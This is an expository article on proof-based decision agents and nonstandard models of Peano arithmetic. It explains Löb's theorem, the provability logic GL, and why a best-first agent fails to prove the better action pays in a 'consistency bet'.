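# Nonstandard models of arithmetic and what proof-based agents cannot prove about their own actions

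## What does a proof-based agent do, and what must it prove?

A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that searches for mathematical proofs that an action would bring a certain payoff, then takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. Researchers in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one, devised such agents to describe choice exactly in a world where everything, including the agent, follows fixed rules. Mathematical logic limits what a theory of the whole numbers can prove, and some of those limits concern the agent's own actions. Nonstandard models of arithmetic underlie these limits. They are structures that satisfy all the usual axioms for the whole numbers but also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. Although an agent never acts in such a structure, what happens there can lead it to reject its best available action.

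### An agent inside its universe

The setting consists of two deterministic programs. The universe, U(), takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U() calls the agent, A(), which returns the number of an action. A() has the complete source code of both programs. (A program can contain a copy of its own source code by a standard trick called quining.) Below, A=1 means "A() returns 1", and U=10 means "U() returns 10".

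U() has no input, so its output is as fixed as the millionth digit of π, and the agent may have nothing to choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with Emmy, an agent who is part of the environment she reasons about. Emmy takes only one action, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

The agent also cannot find out what an action leads to by running U(), because the universe would call the agent, which would run the universe, and so on without end. Replacing the call to A() in the universe's code with a fixed action and running the result works for simple universes, but Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) gives a case where it fails. Suppose the universe also contains a predictor, a program with different code that always returns the same output as the agent. Replacing only the visible call then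 describes an impossible situation, in which the agent takes one action and its infallible predictor has predicted another. Reasoning about the code avoids this. If a proof shows that the two programs agree, the consequences of an action include those that come through the predictor, and nobody has to mark in advance where the agent appears in the universe.

The idea took shape on the web forum LessWrong. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent that treats the universe as a program containing the agent's own algorithm, and chooses its output based on that output's logical consequences. This approach later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai left the reasoning to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), building on Dai and Nesov, replaced that subroutine with a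 search for formal proofs up to a maximum length. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) removed the limit, and most of the later theory starts from that version.

### Proof, soundness and the oracle

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. The agents discussed here normally use Peano arithmetic (PA). Some of its axioms describe how zero, the step to the next number, addition and multiplication behave. PA also includes induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that induction gives PA infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, but that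 a machine can still recognise them all.

PA's sentences are only about numbers, but programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and a suitable code turns every string into a number. This lets us write "A() returns 1" as a sentence of arithmetic. We can also write "PA is consistent" as "no number codes a PA proof of 0=1", a sentence usually called Con(PA).

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers. Soundness is a stronger condition, since a consistent theory can still prove something false. PA is sound because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth.

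A computer can list the theorems of PA one after another, so a search will eventually find any proof that exists. If there is none, the search runs forever, and no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists. Slepnev's 2011 agent therefore consults a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence. Nobody could build such a device, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, because the algorithm is meant to define choosing the best action, not to serve as practical software. PA can still reason about A() and U() because, as Benja Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) points out, "this program halts and returns 1" is an arithmetical sentence even when the program calls an oracle.

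### What the implications mean

The agent asks the oracle about sentences of the form A=a → U=u, which means "if the agent takes action a, the utility is u". These sentences are called action-utility implications here. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains that the implication is intended to stand in for a counterfactual, "if the algorithm were to output a, a utility of u would result".

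The arrow is a poor substitute for "if" in one respect. It is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So if the agent does not take action a, then A=a is false, and every implication that begins with A=a is true. These include both "If the agent takes action a, the utility is a million" and "If the agent takes action a, the utility is zero."

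An agent can therefore choose badly even when it relies on true statements about its actions. A reader's comment under Slepnev's 2010 post describes a universe where action 1 yields 1,000 and any other action yields 5. Suppose an adviser asserts that A=1 → U=1 and that A=2 → U=5. An agent that trusts the adviser takes action 2 and receives 5. Both assertions are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, but the advice was bad because action 1 would have yielded 1,000.

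Provability can distinguish between implications that are both true. PA proves A=1 → U=1,000 from the code of this universe, but it may well have no proof of A=1 → U=1, even when that sentence is true. This works only if PA cannot prove that the agent won't take the action, because once PA proves that A=a is false, it proves every implication that starts from A=a.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the method can fail badly when someone applies it to another program. Take three actions, High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore proves that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If a search for the program's best option tries Med before High, it reports Med as the best. An agent that runs the search on itself does better, for a reason that depends on how it searches.

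### The best-first agent

The agent that matters most for the rest of the subject has a finite list of actions and a finite list of possible utilities. Soares and Fallenstein give the algorithm in essentially this form:

```
def A():
    for u in utilities, best first:
        for a in actions, lowest number first:
            if Provable("A=a → U=u"):
                return a
    return 1        # default action
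```

The function Provable calls the oracle with the current values of a and u. The agent starts with the highest utility on its list and asks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action yields that utility. It takes the first action for which the answer is yes. If no action provably yields the highest utility, the agent tries the next highest, and so on. If every answer is no, it takes action 1 by default. With two actions and four utilities, the agent asks at most eight questions. Researchers often call this algorithm modal UDT, but "best-first agent" is more descriptive.

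Suppose the first yes concerns A=a → U=u. The agent then returns a, so A=a is true. The implication is also true because PA is sound, so U=u, and the agent gets the utility in the proof it acted on. Slepnev's 2010 post already made the point that most of the implications such an agent proves have false antecedents, but when the agent acts on one, it makes that antecedent true.

If PA proved that the agent does not take action a, it would also prove that a yields the best utility on the list, and the search would stop in its first round. The agent could not then take a, because PA would have proved something false. It would have to take some other action that provably, and so truly, yields the best utility. A proof that rules out an action therefore either does not exist or does no harm. Slepnev's 2011 agent guards against such proofs with a separate first step, the chicken rule, under which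 it immediately takes any action that it provably will not take. The best-first agent doesn't need this step because the order of its search has much the same effect.

### Newcomb's problem, the easy case

In Newcomb's problem a predictor fills two boxes before a player chooses. The first box always holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor foresees that the player will take the second box alone, and nothing otherwise. Let action 1 be taking only the second box and action 2 taking both. With the payoffs that Slepnev uses, and a predictor that simply runs the agent's program, the universe looks like this:

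```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    second_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return second_box
    return second_box + 1000
```

PA can prove the consequence of each action from the universe's code, and the proofs don't depend on how A() works. If A=1, the prediction is 1, the second box holds 1,000,000, the choice is 1 and the program returns 1,000,000. If A=2, the second box is empty and the program returns 1,000. So PA proves A=1 → U=1,000,000 and A=2 → U=1,000.

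The agent checks the four utilities suggested by the story in descending order: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. It first checks whether PA proves that action 1 yields 1,001,000. If PA proved this, the agent would take action 1 and, by soundness, receive 1,001,000. But the code gives 1,000,000 for that action, so PA cannot prove it. Similarly, PA cannot prove that action 2 yields 1,001,000, because the code gives 1,000 for that action. Third, the agent checks whether PA proves A=1 → U=1,000,000. It does, so the agent takes only the second box and receives 1,000,000.

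Many philosophers would call this the wrong choice. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes in a variant where the boxes are transparent, on the ground that this guarantees the player 1,000 more than taking one, even though players who take one box mostly end up richer. The dispute is about which choice is rational, and the logic above does not settle it. But in every run of this universe's program, the prediction matches the choice. The agent compares the two outcomes that the code allows and chooses the larger.

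### The consistency bet

Newcomb's problem is easy for the agent because it can prove from the code what each action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein state that, in general, the algorithm can identify the best action only if there is a proof that the action leads to a good outcome. We can construct a case where that condition fails by making a payoff depend on a true statement that PA cannot prove. One example is the consistency bet, which has two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 pays 5 regardless.

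```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    if Provable("0=1"):
        return 0
    return 10
```

PA is consistent, since it is sound and 0=1 is false. The oracle therefore answers no to "0=1", and action 1 gives U=10. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot prove Con(PA). This does not yet settle what the agent does, because the agent needs a proof of A=1 → U=10, not of Con(PA) itself. That proof can use A=1 as a premise, and a premise about the agent's action might carry information about what PA proves.

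The possible utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The fourth question on the agent's list is whether PA proves A=2 → U=5. It clearly does, so the agent takes action 2 unless the answer to an earlier question is yes. Because PA is sound, the answer to two of the earlier questions is no. If PA proved A=2 → U=10, the agent would take action 2 and get 5. If PA proved A=1 → U=5, the agent would take action 1 and get 10. In both cases PA would have proved something false.

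The remaining question is the first one the agent asks, whether PA proves A=1 → U=10. Soundness doesn't rule out a yes, because the agent would then take action 1 and receive 10, making the sentence true. But the oracle answers no, so the agent moves down its list, takes action 2 and receives 5. A one-line program that always returns 1 would have received 10.

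## How can a model of arithmetic say that arithmetic is inconsistent?

We can show that PA proves a sentence by giving one proof. To show that PA does not prove a sentence, such as A=1 → U=10 in the consistency bet, we describe a structure in which every axiom is true and the sentence is false, since we cannot check infinitely many proofs. Rules of inference preserve truth in that structure, so they cannot lead from the axioms to the sentence. Nineteenth-century geometers used this method to show that Euclid's parallel postulate does not follow from his other axioms, by describing geometries that satisfy those axioms but violate the postulate.

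### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

A model of a theory is a structure in which every axiom of the theory is true. For arithmetic, a structure is a collection of elements, including one that serves as zero, with operations for successor, addition and multiplication. "For every number" then means "for every element of the collection", and each sentence of arithmetic is either true or false in the structure. The standard model of PA consists of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the usual operations. When no model is named, "true" means true in the standard model.

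PA has other models. We can show this by adding to PA a new name, c, and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The enlarged theory is consistent, because a proof is finite and so uses only finitely many of the new axioms. If the last one used is c > 1,000, for example, they are all true when c stands for 1,001. Every consistent theory has a model, by a theorem explained below, so the enlarged theory has one. In that model, c names an element larger than every ordinary number.

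PA proves that every number except zero has a predecessor, so c has neighbours c+1, c+2 and so on above it and c−1, c−2 and so on below it. None of these is an ordinary number, since otherwise c would be one too. So c lies in a block that extends endlessly in both directions, like the integers. The element 2c lies in a higher block, because it exceeds c by more than any ordinary number. Half of c, rounded down if necessary, lies in a lower block. So there is no highest or lowest block of this kind. There is also a block between any two others, because if d lies in a higher block than c, the midpoint of c and d lies in a block strictly between theirs.

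Georg Cantor proved that any countable order with these properties has the same shape as the rational numbers. (A collection is countable if its elements can form a list, possibly an endless one.) A countable nonstandard model of PA therefore consists of the ordinary numbers followed by one copy of the integers for every rational number. All countable nonstandard models share this order, but they differ in how their elements add and multiply, and so can differ in which sentences are true. Nobody can inspect these differences by calculation, because Tennenbaum's theorem implies that no program computes both addition and multiplication in such a model.

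PA's induction axioms allow the extra elements because they cover only properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and no formula expresses "is an ordinary number" in a nonstandard model. If some formula did express it, the induction axiom for that formula would imply that every element is ordinary, since zero is ordinary and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary. The extra elements are not ordinary, so the axiom would be false and the structure would not be a model of PA.

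Every model of PA begins with the ordinary numbers, and addition and multiplication work as usual on them. A finite calculation on ordinary numbers therefore has the same result in every model. So if an ordinary number has a property that a finite calculation can check, the sentence "some number has this property" is true in every model of PA. But the sentence can also be true in a nonstandard model when no ordinary number has the property, because a nonstandard element can have it instead.

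### When a sentence is provable

Gödel's completeness theorem implies that PA proves φ exactly when φ is true in every model of PA. If PA proves φ, then φ is true in every model by the observation above about rules of inference. The converse is harder. Kurt Gödel proved it in 1929, and it amounts to the claim that every consistent theory has a model. To see how the converse follows from this claim, suppose that PA does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ (the negation of φ) to the axioms produces no contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from ¬φ would amount to proving φ. So PA with ¬φ has a model, and φ is false in it.

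The name "completeness theorem" can be confusing because Gödel is better known for his incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem shows that the rules of logic are enough to derive every sentence that is true in all models of the axioms. The incompleteness theorems concern the axioms themselves, which leave some sentences true in one model and false in another. Since the standard model is only one of many, a sentence can be true in it without being provable from the axioms.

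The theorem lets a mathematician prove that a sentence has a formal proof without writing the proof out. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used it this way in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, where they proved many of the results in this section in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Formal derivations inside a weak theory of arithmetic would have been unmanageable, so they reasoned about an arbitrary model of that theory instead.

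### What PA proves about provability

Write □φ for the sentence of arithmetic "some number codes a PA proof of φ". The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed false sentence, here 0=1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ is Con(PA). Three facts about □, the derivability conditions, carry most of the theory:

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

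The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why D1, D2 and D3 hold. D1 holds because any proof of φ has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can describe this operation on code numbers. Proving D3 takes about a dozen pages because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA.

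D1 applies only to sentences that PA proves. The implication φ → □φ is false when φ is true but PA does not prove it. The conditions also do not include □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". Every sentence of this form is true, because PA is sound, but PA does not prove them all.

### Löb's theorem

PA proves very few sentences of the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it proves one only if it also proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the result to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Such a sentence could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable. Three years later, Martin Löb showed that PA proves H, because it proves □H → H.

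Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what it says holds, and since its condition is met, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is what S says, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic can express truth. But a formula can express provability, and Löb's proof uses provability in place of truth.

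The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which allows sentences to refer to themselves. For any property that a formula can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The lemma gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves S, then φ".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | Choice of S |
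| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | Line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | Line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | Line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 7 | □S → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | Line 10 and D1 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Up to line 7, the proof shows that a proof of S would yield a proof of φ. It first uses the assumption at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 9 is then the implication equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and φ follows. PA can also carry out this argument about itself, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ for every φ, which is the formalised version of Löb's theorem.

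PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. For every other φ, the completeness theorem gives a model of PA in which "φ is provable" is true but φ is false.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥ yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). If PA proved Con(PA), it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. PA is consistent, so it does not prove Con(PA).

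PA does not prove ¬Con(PA) either, because ¬Con(PA) is false and PA proves no falsehoods. Con(PA) is therefore independent of PA: PA neither proves nor refutes it. Saitou and Noguchi have checked both parts in Lean, carrying out the argument entirely within arithmetic. They also discuss earlier computer-checked versions, including Lawrence Paulson's, which used finite sets instead of numbers, and Russell O'Connor's, which took several of the needed facts as axioms.

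### A world with a proof of 0=1

Adding the false sentence □⊥ to PA gives a consistent theory, PA + ¬Con(PA). If this theory led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove that □⊥ is false, and so would prove Con(PA), which it cannot. By the completeness theorem, PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore has a model, in which every axiom of PA is true and so is the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Such a model is called an inconsistent world here, although it contains no contradiction, since each sentence is either true or false in it and never both.

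□⊥ abbreviates "some number codes a PA proof of 0=1". The inconsistent world must therefore contain an element p that satisfies the formula for "codes a PA proof of 0=1". For each ordinary number, a finite calculation shows that it does not code such a proof. PA proves the result of that calculation, so the result also holds in the inconsistent world. Therefore p cannot be an ordinary number and must be larger than all of them.

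If we decode p as a proof, the result passes every test that arithmetic can express. It has a first line and a last line, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last line is 0=1. But a real proof has finitely many lines of finite length. The object coded by p has lines numbered by nonstandard elements, lines of nonstandard length, or both, so it is infinite when viewed from outside the model, and it does not show that 0=1 follows from the axioms of PA. It still meets the definition of a proof inside the model because we translate "finite" into arithmetic as "as long as some number", and the model has numbers that are infinite from outside.

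In a model of PA where □⊥ is true, every sentence counts as provable, so a provability oracle there would answer yes to every query. PA proves ⊥ → φ for any φ, because a falsehood implies anything. PA therefore proves □(⊥ → φ) by D1, and □⊥ → □φ by D2. Theorems of PA are true in all its models, so □φ is true for every φ wherever □⊥ is true. Both "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent does not take action 1" then count as provable, and so does Con(PA).

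Even so, 0=1 is false in the inconsistent world. PA proves that 0 and 1 are different, and this, like every theorem of PA, is true in every model of PA. □⊥ is true there because a certain very large element exists, which has no bearing on whether zero equals one. So □⊥ → ⊥ is false in this world, which is consistent with the fact that PA cannot prove it.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is not ω-consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency* leaves the question of whether it is as an exercise. For each ordinary number, the theory proves that this number does not code a proof of 0=1 from PA's axioms, yet it also proves that some number does. It also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof of 0=1 from PA's axioms is also a proof from the theory's larger set of axioms.

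### The ladder of consistency statements

Con(PA) is true, so adding it to PA as an axiom gives another sound theory, PA+1. The second incompleteness theorem also applies to PA+1, so PA+1 does not prove Con(PA+1), which we can add as another axiom. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines the sequence of theories built this way. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

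PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes Con(PA), that is, when PA proves □⊥. So the axiom "PA+1 is consistent" can be written ¬□□⊥. In general, the axiom that turns PA+n into PA+(n+1) is ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it.

Barasz and colleagues illustrate what one step adds with a program that always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. PA easily proves that the program does not cooperate. But PA cannot prove that there is no PA proof that it cooperates, because saying that PA does not prove a sentence it refutes is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent. PA+1 easily proves that no such proof exists.

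The ladder also sorts the models of PA. A model has rank 0 if □⊥ is true in it. It has rank 1 if Con(PA) and □□⊥ are both true in it, so that it satisfies PA+1 but not PA+2. In general, a model has rank k if it satisfies PA+k but not PA+(k+1), which means that □ᵏ⊥ is false in it and □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ is true. Every rank occurs because PA+k is consistent and does not prove its own consistency, so it has a model in which "PA+k is consistent" is false.

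Only models of rank 0 are inconsistent worlds. The standard model has no finite rank, because all the consistency statements on the ladder are true in it. Some nonstandard models have no finite rank for the same reason. For example, if the construction that produced c starts with all true sentences of arithmetic instead of just the axioms of PA, it gives a nonstandard model in which exactly the same sentences are true as in the standard model.

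### How □ works at each rank

We can use ranks to calculate what PA proves about provability. □φ is true at rank k exactly when φ is true at every rank below k. In the usual terminology, rank k "sees" all lower ranks. No rank is below 0, so □φ is true at rank 0 for every φ, which matches the description of the inconsistent world.

The rule comes from applying the completeness theorem inside a model. PA can prove a version of that theorem, so in any world M, □φ amounts to "φ is true in every model of PA that can be defined in M". Suppose M has rank k. Then □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ is true in M, so □ᵏ⊥ counts as provable there. It follows that □ᵏ⊥ is true in every model defined in M, so these models all have rank below k. Each lower rank j also occurs among them. If it did not, the implication □ʲ⁺¹⊥ → □ʲ⊥ would count as provable in M, since it is false only in models of rank j. By the formalised Löb's theorem,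 □ʲ⊥ would then count as provable in M too. That would make □ʲ⁺¹⊥ true in M, which is impossible because j is less than k.

This rule covers sentences built only from ⊥, □ and the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Each such sentence has the same truth value in all models of the same rank. The connectives work as usual within a rank, and only evaluating □ requires truth values from other ranks.

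The truth values eventually stop changing as k increases. A sentence □φ is true at rank 0, and if φ is false at some rank, □φ is false at every higher rank. So a boxed sentence can change its value only once, from true to false. If none of the boxed parts of a sentence changes from one rank to the next, none of them ever changes again, because the next step repeats the same calculation. A sentence with n boxes therefore reaches its final value by rank n, and we need to calculate its values only for ranks 0 to n.

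The settled value is the sentence's truth value in the standard model. According to *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013), every sentence of this kind is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only the connectives. Each of these building blocks is false at all sufficiently high ranks. Each is also false in the standard model, since PA proves none of them. A combination of finitely many blocks therefore has the same value in the standard model as at high ranks.

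We can now read three things from a row of truth values:

- PA proves the sentence exactly when it is true at every rank.
- The sentence is true in the standard model exactly when its settled value is "true".
- PA+n proves the sentence exactly when it is true at rank n and all higher ranks.

### Some calculations

The sentence ⊥ is false at every rank. At rank 0, □⊥ is true because there are no lower ranks. At every higher rank, □⊥ is false because rank 0 is below it and ⊥ is false there.

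To evaluate □□⊥, we apply the rule to the values just found for □⊥. The formula □□⊥ is true automatically at rank 0, true at rank 1 because □⊥ is true at rank 0, and false from rank 2 onward because □⊥ is false at rank 1. There is no rank where □⊥ is true and □□⊥ is false, so □⊥ → □□⊥ is true at every rank and PA proves it, as D3 requires.

| Sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above | Does PA prove it? |
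|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | No |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | No |
| □⊥ → □□⊥ | true | true | true | true | Yes |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | No |
| ¬□⊥, or Con(PA) | false | true | true | true | No |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | No |

The converse implication, □□⊥ → □⊥, is true in the standard model but false in models of rank 1, so PA does not prove it. This also follows from Löb's theorem. The implication has the form □φ → φ with □⊥ as φ, so PA would prove it only if PA proved □⊥, which it does not. PA+1 does not prove the implication either, because PA+1 has models of rank 1, but PA+2 does.

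The sentence "PA proves its own consistency", in the last row, has the same values as □⊥, so PA proves that the two are equivalent. One direction of this equivalence is the second incompleteness theorem in a form that PA itself can prove: if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent.

### The logic GL and sentences that refer to themselves

The general theory behind these calculations is a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas may also contain letters that stand for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. GL adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic, □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □(□A → A) → □A, which are D2 and the formalised version of Löb's theorem. Its rules let one infer B from A and A → B, and infer □A once A has been proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if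 PA proves every sentence that results from replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic.

Formulas with letters need worlds that can branch like a tree, because two unrelated unprovable sentences may be true in different combinations. A single line of ranks gives wrong answers for some of these formulas. For example, □(□A → B) ∨ □((B ∧ □B) → A) is true at every rank of any such line, whatever the values of A and B. For both halves to be false, B would have to be false at some lower rank j with A true at every rank below j, and A would have to be false at some lower rank i with B true at i and at every rank below i. This is impossible on a line. If i is below j, A would have to be both true and false at i, and otherwise B would have to be both true and false at j. On a tree, i and j can lie on separate branches, so GL does not prove the formula. For formulas without letters, the line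 is enough, which Saitou and Noguchi have also checked in Lean. Deciding whether a formula with letters is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. According to Arbital's *Provability logic*, an entry on a website of mathematical explanations, an algorithm can decide the case without letters in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the length of the formula.

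The same scheme handles sentences that refer to themselves, provided that every self-reference is inside a box. The value at rank k then depends only on values at lower ranks, so we can calculate upwards from rank 0 without circularity. For example, PA proves that Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to ¬□G, the statement that G is not provable. At rank 0 every sentence of the form □φ is true, so □G is true and G is false. At every rank from 1 upwards, □G is false because G is false at rank 0, and so G is true.

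These are the values of Con(PA), so PA proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent. Henkin's sentence H, with H ↔ □H, is true at rank 0, therefore at rank 1, and so on at every rank. This agrees with Löb's answer that PA proves H. A sentence N that is equivalent to the provability of its own negation (N ↔ □¬N) is true at rank 0 and false at every higher rank, so it is equivalent to □⊥.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general result, known as the fixed point theorem, in 1975. If a formula A(p) contains the letter p only inside boxes, there is a formula B without p that GL proves equivalent to A(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. This kind of self-reference can therefore always be eliminated. The theorem applies to the best-first agent in the consistency bet because the agent's code refers to its own action only through questions to the oracle, each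 of which is represented by a box.

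## How does one inconsistent world block the proof that an action is good?

In the consistency bet, action 1 would yield 10, but the best-first agent settles for 5 because PA does not prove A=1 → U=10. There is no proof because the implication is false in an inconsistent world, where the agent takes action 1 and receives 0.

### The argument in three steps

An action-utility implication A=a → U=u is false in a model of PA exactly when the agent takes action a in that model and receives a utility other than u. If even one such model exists, PA cannot prove the implication, however strange the model is and however well the action would turn out in the standard model.

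In an inconsistent world, the oracle answers yes to every question, so the best-first agent gets a yes to its first question and returns action 1. It does this in every universe, because the payoffs don't affect the answers and its action depends only on the order of the questions.

Other proof-based agents behave similarly. Slepnev's 2011 agent starts by applying the chicken rule, so in an inconsistent world it takes whichever action it checks first. Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that goes through a separate list of utilities for each action and records the first one it can prove for that action. In an inconsistent world it records the top entry of every list, then takes the action whose top entry is highest.

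Suppose the agent takes action a in an inconsistent world and receives v. The implication A=a → U=u is then false in that world for every u other than v, so v is the only utility that PA could prove for action a. If the action would yield more than v, PA cannot prove it.

A LessWrong user called Karl stated this result in 2013, in a discussion of the chicken rule. Karl pointed out that, for the action it checks first, Slepnev's agent can prove no utility except the one it receives in a model where PA is inconsistent. Karl's example was a game between two agents, but the claim was general. Whatever the agent's design, PA has a model in which every sentence is provable, and PA cannot prove anything that is false in that model.

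### The consistency bet, rank by rank

The argument shows that PA does not prove A=1 → U=10. PA proves an implication exactly when it is true at every rank, so to find out what PA does prove, we need the agent's action at each one. The agent and the universe give us five sentences, A=1, A=2, U=10, U=5 and U=0. The universe's code makes three of them easy to express:

- U=10 ↔ (A=1 and ¬□⊥)
- U=5 ↔ A=2
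- U=0 ↔ (A=1 and □⊥)

The agent's action depends on which of its six questions is the first to be answered yes. Each question has the form □(A=a → U=u), so the sentences about the agent refer to themselves only inside boxes. *A primer on provability logic* explains that the fixed point theorem also holds for several sentences that refer to one another in this way. The agent's code therefore allows only one behaviour, which the calculation below describes.

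At rank 0, the answer to every question about whether PA proves a statement is yes. The agent first checks whether PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and because the answer is yes, it takes action 1. But the outcome also depends on whether PA proves 0=1. That answer is also yes, so the agent receives 0.

At rank 1, a sentence counts as provable if it is true at rank 0. The implication A=1 → U=10 is false at rank 0, so the answer to the first question is now no. The second question is whether A=2 → U=10 is provable. The answer is yes, because the agent does not take action 2 at rank 0, which makes the implication true there. The agent therefore takes action 2, again expecting 10, and receives 5.

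At rank 2, a sentence counts as provable only if it is true at both lower ranks. A=1 → U=10 is still false at rank 0, and A=2 → U=10 is now false at rank 1, so neither is provable. A=1 → U=5 is not provable either, because the agent takes action 1 at rank 0 and receives 0. A=2 → U=5 is provable, so the agent takes action 2 and receives 5, as expected. The same sentences are provable at rank 3, so nothing changes at higher ranks.

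| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A=1 → U=10 provable? | yes | no | no | no |
| Is A=2 → U=10 provable? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is A=1 → U=5 provable? | yes | no | no | no |
| Is A=2 → U=5 provable? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is A=1 → U=0 provable? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is A=2 → U=0 provable? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is 0=1 provable? | yes | no | no | no |
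| Action | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column also gives the answers in the standard model. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5, as expected. But PA also proves A=1 → U=0, which says that the better action would pay nothing. This implication is true at rank 0, where the agent takes action 1 and receives 0, and it is true at every other rank because the agent does not take action 1 there. (PA can also derive it directly, using Löb's theorem.)

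In the standard model the agent never asks about A=1 → U=0, because it stops at the fourth question. The proof still exists, and an agent that looks up the consequences of both actions before choosing, as Slepnev's 2011 agent does, would compare 0 with 5 and also take action 2. If Slepnev's agent checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 at rank 0 and action 2 at every higher rank, as the best-first agent does.

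### What the premise A=1 tells PA

The table shows that A=1 and □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, are both true at rank 0 and false at all other ranks. PA therefore proves that the two are equivalent. So PA also proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the bet is lost.

This depends on the order of the agent's questions. If the agent asks about action 2 before action 1 at each utility, and everything else is unchanged, it takes action 2 at rank 0 and receives 5. At rank 1 it first asks about A=2 → U=10, and the answer is no because that implication is false at rank 0. It then asks about A=1 → U=10, and the answer is yes because the agent does not take action 1 at rank 0. So it takes action 1, and since PA is consistent at rank 1, it receives 10. From then on A=1 → U=10 is true at every rank, and the agent takes action 1 in the standard model as well.

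| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 first: action, utility | 1, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Action 2 first: action, utility | 2, 5 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |

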